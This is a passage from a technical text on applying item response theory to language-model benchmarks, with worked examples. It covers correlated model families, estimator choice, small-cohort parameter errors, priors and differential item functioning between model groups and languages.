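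The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of members in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. For 50 families of 20 models with ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 models therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/6.7 = 149 independent ones, and standard errors are √6.7, or 2.6, times as large as they would be if the models were independent. By the same formula, Kohli's nine judges, with ρ = 0.39, are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

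| Cohort | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 families of 20 (1,000 models) | 345 | 149 | 70 |
| 50 families of 40 (2,000 models) | 408 | 157 | 71 |
| 100 families of 10 (1,000 models) | 526 | 270 | 137 |

At ρ = 0.3, doubling the size of every family adds the equivalent of only eight independent models, while spreading the original 1,000 models over twice as many families adds 121. With 50 families, the effective number cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many fine-tunes the leaderboard includes. Deleting exact duplicates makes little difference, since 869 models in 50 equal groups are equivalent to 147 independent ones.

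The formula is exact for an average over families of equal size, such as an item's pass rate, but item parameters are not averages. Discrimination is more like the slope of a regression line, for which the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ, where ρₓ is the correlation between siblings' trait levels and ρₑ is the correlation between their errors at a given trait level. If ρₑ is zero, the design effect is 1 however similar the trait levels are. If ρₑ is 0.3 and ρₓ is 0.8, it is 5.6, and the 1,000 models give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Similar trait levels therefore inflate the design effect only when siblings' errors are also correlated. The slope formula is only a guide, because an item's curve is not a straight line and θ is itself an estimate.

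The correlation also varies between items. If one developer's training data contained a question, that developer's models may all pass it, while their results on another item are no more correlated than those of unrelated models. A single ρ for the battery does not capture this variation. Shared errors can also bias an estimate, for example when most of the strong models in a cohort belong to the family trained on the question. *Impact of Ignoring Nested Data Structures on Ability Estimation* (2014) describes the research on clustered samples in latent trait models as mixed, with no established best practice.

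Paquin and Jain think the redundancy in their cohort does not harm item parameters estimated from 1,000 models. This is right if the redundant models only have similar trait levels, but too optimistic if model families also share errors on particular items. Paquin and Jain do expect redundancy to distort statistics that count models. For example, 22% of the 50 models with the best overall scores are not among the 50 best on science and mathematics questions, and removing duplicates raises that share to 28.8%.

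### Validation by family

Splitting the models into random halves hides most of the dependence within families. With 50 families of 20, each half gets about ten models from every family. If the models in a family share a mistake on an item, the item looks harder in both halves, and both estimates are off by about the same amount. The item's pass rates in the two halves then differ only about as much as they would if all 1,000 models were unrelated. If the team assigns whole families to one half or the other, the typical difference is about 2.6 times as large. Paquin and Jain's correlation of 0.992 between random halves has this weakness.

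A stricter check is to calibrate the items without one family, predict that family's answers from the resulting parameters, and repeat this for every family. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system for recommending language models, argues for holding out whole families because a random hold-out covers only the population that the system has already learned from. Its test set consists of entire recent families, totaling 4,943 models.

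Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, measured how much prediction accuracy drops for models from an unseen family. They predicted models' full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions, using results from 30 other models. For a method based partly on IRT, the typical error rose from 2.33 points with an ordinary split to 2.61 when the 30 models included no relatives of the tested ones, and the rank correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.86. The 95% intervals around the two errors just overlap. The loss is modest, but errors on single items partly cancel in a total score, which makes it a lenient test.

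Unseen trait levels increase the error more. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the 30 models from the weaker half and tested on the strongest 30%, the same method's error rose from 2.35 to 4.28. The error of their own regression method, the most accurate on ordinary splits, rose from 1.93 to 11.36. New models are often both unrelated to the old cohort and stronger than it, so a test that leaves out families of average strength understates the error to expect on them.

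The average over families can also mislead, so a team should look at the result for each family. For models that turn text into numerical vectors, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that predictions explained 87% of the variance in scores for one left-out family and 32% for another. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these tests, on the grounds that the families are few and not interchangeable.

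To get standard errors, a team can resample families instead of models. It draws 50 families with replacement, keeps all members of each, recalibrates the items, puts the results on the original scale and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard error of an item's difficulty is its standard deviation over the repetitions. This method is unreliable with only a handful of families. The choice of what to resample can matter a great deal. Yang and Chen, who resampled questions rather than models, found that the leaderboard scores of five fine-tuned Qwen models correlated at 0.46 when they drew single questions and at 0.92 when they drew whole MMLU subjects.

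Weighting addresses unequal family sizes. Suppose one family has 314 models and 49 others have 14 each, with ρ = 0.3. An unweighted pass rate from these 1,000 models is only as precise as one from 30 independent models, because one family dominates. Giving every family the same total weight raises that number to 143. But the weights also change the population, so the estimate now describes a typical family rather than a typical leaderboard entry, and an unusual family with one member counts as much as Llama.

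An analyst can also build families into the statistical model. Cai and colleagues make each language model's trait level the sum of a family effect and a part that depends on features such as its size and training data. This accounts for similar trait levels within a family, but not for errors that models in the same family share on a particular item. To represent those errors, the analyst would need a separate effect for every combination of family and item, which comes to 250,000 effects for 50 families and 5,000 items.

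Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that one effect per language family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the family's internal structure, and that researchers increasingly use trees of descent. A tree could place two fine-tunes of one checkpoint closer together than two sizes of the same release. But a tree cannot represent a merged model, which has several parents.

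All these methods need correct family labels, and a model's name may not show its family. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. After the fit, a team can compare models' answers and treat any pair that agrees far more than θ predicts as one family.

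## Estimating item parameters from few models

Most cohorts would be small for the number of parameters being estimated even if none of their models were related. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models, or three answers per parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 96 answers per parameter, with up to 192 models and two parameters per item.

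Each item's curve is estimated from one answer per model, so adding items does not ease this shortage, although it does help locate each model on the trait. The table gives approximate standard errors for a 2PL item with a = 1, assuming unrelated models whose trait levels are known exactly and follow a standard normal distribution.

| Models | Error of a (b = 0) | Error of b (b = 0) | Error of a (b = 2) | Error of b (b = 2) |
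|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Halving an error takes four times as many models. The formula is for large samples, so the row for 12 models understates the errors. The hard item has larger errors because few models have θ near 2, where its curve crosses 50%.

### Estimators and the trait distribution

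Joint maximum likelihood estimates each model's trait level, θ, along with the item parameters. The software alternates between estimating the trait levels with the item parameters fixed and estimating the item parameters with the trait levels fixed, until the probability of the whole response matrix stops rising. The method assumes nothing about how the trait is distributed, but the item estimates can stay wrong however many models the team adds, because each new model adds another unknown θ. Neyman and Scott described this incidental parameters problem in 1948, and Paquin and Jain cited it as their reason for avoiding the method.

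Joint maximum likelihood overestimates the difficulty gap in a 1PL battery of two items with b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. Among models that pass exactly one item, 73% pass item 1. The method places all these models midway between the two estimated difficulties, because the expected number of passes there is one. At that midpoint, the log-odds of passing item 1 are half the estimated gap. The observed log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27) = 1, so the estimated gap is 2, twice the true gap. Adding more models would not reduce this error.

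With J items, the gap is too large by a factor of about J/(J − 1), which hardly matters for a battery of 1,000 items. But items and models have interchangeable roles in the Rasch model, so with N models and very many items, the estimated gaps between the models' trait levels are too large by a factor of about N/(N − 1). With 12 models, they are about 9% too large.

Joint fits remain attractive because they are fast. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted one to six benchmark suites with results from 2,211 models, and their method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the next fastest. Their identifiability theorem covers only the rank order of the trait levels and item parameters, but a team also needs the values to score a new model on a few items.

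Marginal maximum likelihood averages over a population of trait levels instead of estimating each model's level. The analyst usually assumes that this population is standard normal. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), uses the current item parameters to calculate the probability that each model is at each level on a grid. It then re-estimates every item's curve using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. With enough models, the item estimates approach the true values if the response function and the assumed distribution are right.

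The ability distribution of a cohort with many small models and a few very strong ones may be far from normal. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues dropped models below the 0.1st percentile to bring the distribution closer to normal. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) compared calibrations that assumed a normal distribution with calibrations that estimated its shape from the data. Across 496 pairs of fits, the predicted test scores differed by a median of 0.077 per item, on a scale where a pass counts as 1. Neither fit is the truth, so this figure measures how sensitive the predictions are to the normality assumption rather than how large their errors are.

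Bayesian sampling, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), puts a prior distribution on the item parameters as well as on the traits. It draws thousands of sets of parameter values, and sets that better fit the priors and the answers are drawn more often. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are, but the sampling is slow on large batteries.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, often independent normal curves, and finds the member closest to the distribution that MCMC would sample from. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that this is as accurate as MCMC and orders of magnitude faster. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, however, the variational package py-irt was much less accurate than the other methods, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. Paquin and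 Jain used variational inference with 1,000 models per item, enough for the answers to outweigh the prior. With a few dozen models, the prior has much more influence.

Neural estimators also drop the normal distribution. PSN-IRT, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, uses one network to turn a model's identifier into θ and another to turn an item's identifier into a difficulty, a discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling on the pass rate. Since every model gets its own θ, this is close to a joint fit. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, against 72% for a maximum-likelihood fit of the same curves. But an estimator can predict answers well even if its item parameters are poor. When the researchers retrained PSN-IRT on random subsets of the items, with the same 12 models, the discriminations correlated with those from the full fit at only 0.74 to 0.82.

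*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to this network and compares its predicted probabilities with held-out answers. The average gap was 0.05–0.07 when only θ varied. It rose to 0.18–0.26 when a and b varied together, and ten times as much data did not reduce it. Fixing a at its best estimate reduced the gap to about 0.08, so the later analyses treat a as known for each item. The resulting intervals leave out uncertainty about a, which is often large in a small cohort.

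### Simulations with known parameters

Researchers cannot tell from real response matrices which estimator is best, because the true parameters are unknown. Jiang and colleagues therefore simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and trait distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type across 18,000 conditions. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when the cohort was small or its trait distribution was not normal.

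A large battery with a small cohort can have both problems, so faster software alone cannot solve them. Qu and colleagues met the first problem on real data when the EM program mirt did not converge on the four of their six suites that had more than 1,000 items, even with 2,211 models. They attribute this to ill-conditioned data, such as items on which nearly all models give the same result.

A fit that converges still needs checking. Li, Tang and colleagues used a statistic called M₂, which compares the observed results on single items and pairs of items with those the fitted curves predict. They converted it to an error index on which values below 0.05 count as good and values up to 0.08 as acceptable. Their fits to five benchmarks scored between 0.044 and 0.069. The published tinyBenchmarks fits failed badly on the same index, which they attribute to estimating up to 15 traits from 395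 models. A good value means that the curves describe the data well overall, but the parameters of individual items may still be imprecise.

### Runaway discrimination and difficulty

Suppose six models have θ = −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the upper three happen to pass an item that the lower three fail. With b = 0, the probability of these answers depends on a as follows.

| Discrimination a | Probability of the six answers |
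|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

The probability keeps rising towards 1 as a increases, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate of a. Software stops at some large number that depends on its settings. The answers don't determine b either, since a very steep curve fits equally well anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The pattern is only weak evidence that the item is steep, because if 1,000 items all had a = 1 and b = 0, about 140 would separate these six models perfectly by chance.

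Difficulty estimates become extreme when nearly all models give the same result. If every model passes, lowering b always improves the fit, and analysts usually remove the item. If 99 of 100 models pass and the one failure comes from a model of average strength, we can estimate that an average model passes about 99% of the time, so its log-odds of passing, −ab, are about ln(99) = 4.6. But a single failure gives very little information about the slope, a. If a = 1, then b = −4.6, but if a = 0.2, then b = −23.

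A large cohort does not always prevent this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, calibrated MMLU on results from thousands of leaderboard entries. Of the 270 high-school mathematics questions, 121 got a discrimination of exactly zero, which leaves b undefined. They warn that when a is close to zero, one item's difficulty can dominate the average for a whole subject.

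### Priors and the split-half check

As with θ, a prior keeps the estimates finite. For the item that separates the six models, suppose that the logarithm of a has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, which makes values near 1 the most plausible. With b fixed at 0, combining this prior with the answers gives an estimate of a = 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 2.8. The answers rule out only low values of a, so the prior determines how large the estimate is.

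Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a prior of this kind on each discrimination and a normal prior on each intercept (−ab). To test the effect, they split their cohort into random halves and fitted a 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination the items kept in the other half, averaging over ten splits.

| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
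|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss occurs because picking items by their estimated discrimination also picks those with the largest overestimates. Suppose that 400 items all have a = 1, and that fitting them to half of a 192-model cohort gives each estimate a standard error of 0.27. By chance alone, the highest 25 estimates would average about 1.53. The errors in the other half are new, so the same items would average about 1 there, or 65% of their fitted discrimination. The losses on AdvBench and HarmBench without priors are larger still, as one would expect if some of the 25 items had separated the models in one half of the cohort almost perfectly.

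Priors raise these percentages partly because they pull the estimates in both halves towards the same value. A prior strict enough to force every a to 1 would give 100% without making the estimates any more accurate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, so the improvement is probably not just an artefact. Still, the selected items lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination, and the check is lenient because random halves share model families.

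Such losses matter for adaptive tests, which favour items with high discrimination. Information grows with a², so an item that keeps 70% of its fitted discrimination provides only 49% of the expected information at θ = b. A test that stops once it reaches a target standard error will then stop too early.

Difficulty estimates appear steadier, though the evidence is thin. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a calibration on 12 models and refits that each left one model out. The average correlation between the new and original difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark compared. But each refit kept 11 of the 12 models, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in *RIDE*.

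### More information from each model

A team that cannot find more unrelated models can try to learn more from each one. A model that samples its answers may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, so repeated runs estimate its chance of passing. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that human testing has no equivalent, because each person answers each item essentially once.

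In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), with 50 stored runs of Qwen3-8B per item, separate blocks of runs agreed more closely as block size grew from 5 to 25. Cutting the runs from 20 to 15 left 90% to 98% of the decisions about which items to review unchanged, while cutting the models from six to three left only 66% to 95% unchanged. The comparison is not quite fair because the second cut is proportionally larger, but it suggests that additional runs are a poor substitute for additional models.

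Takayama and Shimizu explain that repeated runs can reduce the noise in a model's answers but do not add respondents. Suppose an item's curve predicts a 60% chance of passing for a model that passes 95% of the time because its training data contained something similar. A thousand runs would measure the 95% very precisely, but the item would still look too easy. Calibrating on repeated runs from a few models therefore assumes that each model's true chance of passing is close to the item's curve.

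For multiple-choice items, the probability that a model assigns to the correct option can replace the pass or fail. Takayama and Shimizu put this fraction, q, directly into the usual log-likelihood:

q ln P(θ) + (1 − q) ln(1 − P(θ))

When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula. In their simulations with 100 items, adding 50 models with known answer probabilities to 100 pass-or-fail models made the item parameters slightly more precise than adding 100 more pass-or-fail models did. But adding a few pass-or-fail models to a cohort with answer probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier pass-or-fail answers equal weight.

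*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) reports a far larger gain. In its simulation of the 1PL, answer probabilities from two models were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, whereas pass-or-fail data required at least 64 models. The simulated probabilities followed the item curves exactly, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the 1PL, the log-odds of such a probability are θ − b, so the probabilities from even one model give the differences between all the difficulties. Matching that precision with repeated runs would take about 2,500 runs per item at a 50% pass rate. Real models also depart from the curves, and more runs do not reduce those departures.

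The gains for the 2PL were smaller. In their study of real repeated runs, with up to 2,500 runs per question, Truong and colleagues calibrated on eight models at a time. They used the 1PL for their main results because the 2PL typically needs more models.

Combining the two formats also assumes they have the same expected value. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6, but it passes every question if the evaluator counts only its most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu found a shift in the same direction for 22 models that appear on both the Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied probabilities, and HELM, which supplied passes and failures, with the HELM data tending to give higher trait estimates. Many commercial models do not expose answer probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single next-word probability to use.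 A probe that asks for free text and relies on a judge has no answer options, so repeated runs are the practical choice for such probes.

A team could also predict a new item's parameters from its text before any model has answered it. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, converted questions from 11 HELM scenarios, such as mathematics, into numerical vectors and trained a network to predict item characteristics from them. The predictions worked well for new questions from the same scenario. For questions from other scenarios, the method could still rank models on a given question to some extent, but it ranked questions by difficulty for a given model much closer to chance. These results are the 90th percentile over questions or models, so typical results are worse.

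Text-based prediction assumes that wording relates to difficulty in the same way for old and new items. This assumption is hard to defend for a probe written to capture a new behaviour. Even on familiar benchmarks, PSN-IRT's accuracy fell from 80% to 78% when Zhou, Huang and colleagues replaced its identifiers with text-based vectors. They argue that questions with similar meanings need not have similar measurement properties. A text-based prediction can still reasonably serve as the centre of a prior, which the models' answers can then override.

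### Requirements for a new probe

A new probe needs both passes and failures, from models on both sides of its difficulty. The formula behind the first table implies that a standard error of 0.3 for b requires about 54 unrelated models if the probe has a = 1 and its difficulty equals the cohort's average ability. It requires about 357 if the difficulty is two standard deviations higher. Recruiting stronger models reduces the number needed for the harder probe much faster than recruiting more average ones. Both numbers rise if the models are related and share errors.

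A simulation can replace this rough formula. The tutorial *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* describes the general approach. For a new probe, the team picks plausible parameters, simulates answers from models with the trait levels in its cohort, estimates the parameters with the priors it plans to use, and repeats this several hundred times. The spread of the estimates around the chosen values is the error to expect. The simulated families should share errors, or the simulation will underestimate the estimation error.

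After collecting real answers, the team can refit the probe with a prior twice as wide. If the discrimination *a* changes a lot, as it did from 1.4 to 2.8 for the item that separated six models, the cohort has too little data to determine it. The team should also calibrate the probe separately on each half of the model families and compare the estimates. Until the parameters are stable in both checks, the team can give the probe to every new model and report the pass rate, but exclude the probe when calculating θ.

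## Differential item functioning between groups of models

The correlation of 0.832 between early and recent MMLU difficulties indicates that many items changed in difficulty relative to one another, but it does not show which ones. To find them, analysts test each item for differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if models with the same trait level but from different groups have different chances of passing it. One group is called the reference group and the other the focal group.

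### Group averages and fairness

Groups of models can have different pass rates because their trait levels differ, which psychometricians call "impact" rather than DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind on HarmBench, where closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507. The researchers flagged no item for DIF when they compared closed and open-weight models of similar estimated refusal ability.

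An item with DIF can still be fair. Suppose one developer's models refuse more hacking requests than another developer's models that are equally strict overall. A hacking item then has DIF on a general refusal scale. If the team wants the battery to cover hacking, it has reason to keep the item. If the gap instead comes from the judge misreading one developer's refusals, the team should fix the scoring. The statistics are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the item and the answers to tell them apart.

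### Shifted and crossing curves

In the table, the item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0 for the reference group. With uniform DIF, the item has the same discrimination for the focal group but a difficulty of 0.6. With non-uniform DIF, it has the same difficulty for the focal group but a discrimination of 0.5.

| Trait level θ | Reference | Focal, uniform DIF | Focal, non-uniform DIF |
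|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Uniform DIF shifts the curve sideways. The focal group's log-odds of passing are lower by 0.6 at every trait level, although the gap in probability is widest near the middle of the curve. Non-uniform DIF changes the slope, so the gap in log-odds depends on θ. Here the curves cross at θ = 0, and the item favours the focal group among weak models and the reference group among strong ones. The curves can also cross where there are few models. For example, a focal curve with a = 0.5 and b = −3 meets the reference curve at θ = 3, so it is higher for nearly all models.

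The area between the curves measures the size of the DIF. For the shifted curve, the area is 0.6, which equals the difference in difficulty. For the crossing curves, the unsigned area is 1.39, but the signed area is zero because the two halves cancel, so an analyst who computes only the signed area would miss the DIF.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

In the most common DIF test, the analyst sorts models into strata by total score or estimated trait level and compares the two groups' results on the item within each stratum. The test doesn't require fitted curves. In this example, each stratum has 100 models from each group.

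| Stratum | Reference passes | Reference failures | Focal passes | Focal failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trait level | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Higher trait level | 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 |

The odds ratio in the lower stratum is (60 × 55)/(40 × 45) = 1.83, and in the higher one it is (80 × 32)/(20 × 68) = 1.88. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure pools them by dividing each product by the number of models in its stratum and adding before taking the ratio:

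(60 × 55/200 + 80 × 32/200) / (40 × 45/200 + 20 × 68/200) = 29.3/15.8 = 1.85

At the same trait level, a reference model's odds of passing are therefore 1.85 times a focal model's odds. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(1.85) = −1.45

A negative delta means that the item favours the reference group. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual classes, which are based on the absolute value of delta. Values below 1 are class A (negligible DIF), values from 1 up to 1.5 are class B (moderate DIF), and values of 1.5 or more are class C (large DIF). The example is therefore near the top of class B. If a reference model has a 50% chance of passing the item, an equally strong focal model has about a 39%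 chance at the lower limit of class B and a 35% chance at the lower limit of class C.

A significance test accompanies the effect size. Without DIF, the reference group would be expected to pass 52.5 and 74 times in the two strata, but it passed 60 and 80 times. The test statistic is 7.6, well above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. With the same percentages and a fifth as many models, delta would still be −1.45, but the statistic would be about 1.1. The cut-off is also valid only for unrelated models, so related models that share errors can produce a significant result too easily.

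The pooled ratio misses crossing curves. If 100 models from each group had θ = −2 and 100 from each had θ = 2, the crossing item in the earlier table would give odds ratios of 0.37 and 2.7, which pool to exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect such an item, because it models the log-odds of passing as

β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where G is 0 for reference models and 1 for focal ones. A nonzero β₂ with β₃ = 0 is uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ is non-uniform DIF.

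Stratifying works poorly when the groups differ greatly in trait level. If the strata are wide, the stronger group is still ahead within each one, so the procedure counts some impact as DIF. Narrow strata reduce this problem, but some then contain too few models from one group. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied the procedure to safety prompts in several languages, where the language itself had a large effect. About 32% of the item-language combinations gave no result because of sparse or empty strata, and nearly all items fell into class C.

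### Tests on fitted parameters

Lord's test compares the item parameters directly. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes the steps for a test given to students. The analyst calibrates the items separately in each group, puts both sets of parameters on one scale, and tests whether they are equal. Suppose an item's difficulty is 0.5 in the reference group, with a standard error of 0.15, and 1.1 in the focal group, with a standard error of 0.20. The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. The test statistic is (0.6/0.25)² = 5.76, again above 3.84. For the 2PL, the test compares difficulty and discrimination together.

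In a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits two versions of an item response model to both groups' answers together. The first version gives the item the same parameters in both groups, and the second lets them differ. If the second version makes the answers much more probable, the analyst flags the item.

Cichrová and colleagues translate the ETS classes into differences in difficulty. For an item with a = 1, moderate DIF starts at a difference of 0.43 and large DIF at 0.64. For a = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.28 and 0.43, because the same difference in difficulty changes a steeper item's log-odds more. In their simulations, an area of 0.4 between the two groups' curves usually went undetected in samples of 500 or fewer. Few cohorts of language models are larger than 500, so an absence of flags is weak evidence that a battery has no DIF.

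### The anchor circularity

Each of these tests compares models at the same trait level, but the trait estimate comes from items that may have DIF. Leaving the tested item out of a total score does not remove DIF in the other items. Lord's test needs anchors, which are items with equal parameters in both groups, to put the two calibrations on one scale. The analyst therefore has to identify some DIF-free items before testing the others.

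Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five Rasch items. The first three are invariant, and the other two are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. The table adds a version that sets the average shift to zero.

| Item | True shift | Item 5 as anchor | Average set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
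| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Focal group's mean trait, relative to its true value | 0 | +0.8 | +0.28 |

An analyst who wrongly picks item 5 as the anchor concludes that the invariant items are harder for the focal group and that the group is stronger than it is. More data would not correct the mistake, because all three columns predict exactly the same answers.

The differences between items are the same in every column. For example, item 4 is always 0.6 easier for the focal group relative to item 1. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items. The answers determine only how difficult items are relative to one another. A nonzero difference is evidence that two items no longer behave alike across the groups, but it doesn't show which one changed.

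*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) uses a hypothetical example to show how the choice of anchor items affects group comparisons. Primary and secondary school pupils answer three items: a subtraction, an exercise on the order of operations and a sum of fractions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third items is the same in both groups, but the subtraction's difficulty relative to those two items differs between the groups. One could anchor on the second and third items because they form a majority, or on the subtraction because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. Both choices fit the data equally well. With a pass mark fixed on the primary pupils' scale, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first choice and about 10% under the second.

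Real tests can split the same way. Bechger and colleagues compared 12-year-olds who took 15 intelligence-test items on a computer with others who took them on paper. The items looked identical in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed. They appeared to form three clusters, of seven, five and three items. Within each cluster, the differences in difficulty between items were stable across the two versions. Any cluster could serve as the anchor, and each would give a different comparison of the two groups. The researchers suspect that such clusters measure different abilities, so DIF may indicate a second trait.

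### Purification, anchor selection and robust methods

Purification starts with all items in the matching score. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones, recomputes the trait levels from the rest, and repeats until the set stops changing. This works when few items have DIF and the first matching score is nearly right. If many items shift in one direction, the first score already contains the shift, and the procedure may discard invariant items and keep ones with DIF, so a stable final set does not prove that its items are invariant. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF Analysis*, dispute the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate.

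Other procedures build a small anchor from the items that look most stable. A longer anchor fixes the scale more precisely as long as none of its items have DIF, but such items are easier to keep out of a short one. The choice of anchor can change which items appear to have DIF. In a 13-question university exam analysed in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), anchoring on the first question made almost every other question appear to differ between two groups of students. With another anchor, only three questions differed much, and the first question was one of them.

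Robust methods use all the items but limit the influence of outliers. One such method for Rasch items takes the median shift as the zero point. In the five-item example, the median is 0, so the method recovers the true column. But if the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two invariant items would look like the ones with DIF. Regularisation has a similar weakness. It penalises every nonzero shift, which pushes small shifts to exactly zero. This favours the scale on which the shifts are smallest overall, which may be the wrong one when DIF is widespread.

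These methods replace a known anchor with an assumption about the pattern of DIF, often that most items have none. Bechger and colleagues ask analysts to state the assumption so that readers can disagree with it. The data cannot justify this assumption, but outside knowledge sometimes can. If a team worries that recent models saw the old items in training, it could anchor on items that it wrote later and never published. It should also avoid using the same answers to choose anchors and to test the remaining items, because the usual error rates assume that the analyst knew the anchors in advance.

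### DIF between developers and model families

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to each item. A 5% cut-off would flag about 20 items by chance, so they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, took the largest statistic from each, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the cut-off. Thirteen items exceeded it.

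Stewart and colleagues then estimated refusal separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. When they matched models within each type, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to one. One explanation is that a single score mixes several behaviours on which the developers differ. They also point out that matching on a score built only from the contextual items, for example, can hide a real difference between developers on those items. The drop in flags therefore does not rule out real differences.

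The groups are also very small. Even for an item that half the models pass, the standard error of delta with 21 and 11 unrelated models is about 1.7, which is larger than the lower limit of class C. Only very large differences can reach the cut-off, and sibling models that share an error can produce them.

Paquin and Jain had far more models for MMLU. They divided the models into ten bands by ability, used the 319 Llama models as the reference group and compared three other families with them.

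| Focal family | MMLU items in class B or C |
|---|---|
| Mixtral | 42.9% |
| Solar | 44.9% |
| Yi | 30.2% |

Only about a third of the items (4,714 of 14,042) were in class A for all three families. In each family, the share in class B or C was 7 to 8 percentage points higher among science and mathematics items than among the others. This difference remained after a second pass that matched models on the class A items alone.

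These rates are partly due to chance, because delta can exceed 1 even when an item has no DIF. With 319 reference models and 50 unrelated focal models, the standard error of delta is at least 0.7, so about 16% of DIF-free items would be put in class B or C. Errors shared within a family raise that percentage. The rates are still high enough to doubt that one set of MMLU parameters suits every family equally well. They can't be compared with the 13 flags on HarmBench, because Stewart and colleagues used a strict significance cut-off, while the ETS classes depend on effect size.

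### Translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied DIF analysis to translations. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, a seven-language version of MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers calibrated each language separately and compared the item difficulties with those in English.

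An ordinary DIF analysis compares how different groups of models respond to the same item. Here the same models answer both the English and Swahili versions of each item, so a shift between languages cannot come from a different cohort. It may come from the translation, or from models knowing the relevant words or facts in only one language. A model can also be less able in Swahili overall, so the comparison still needs anchors to separate that general loss from trouble with particular items.

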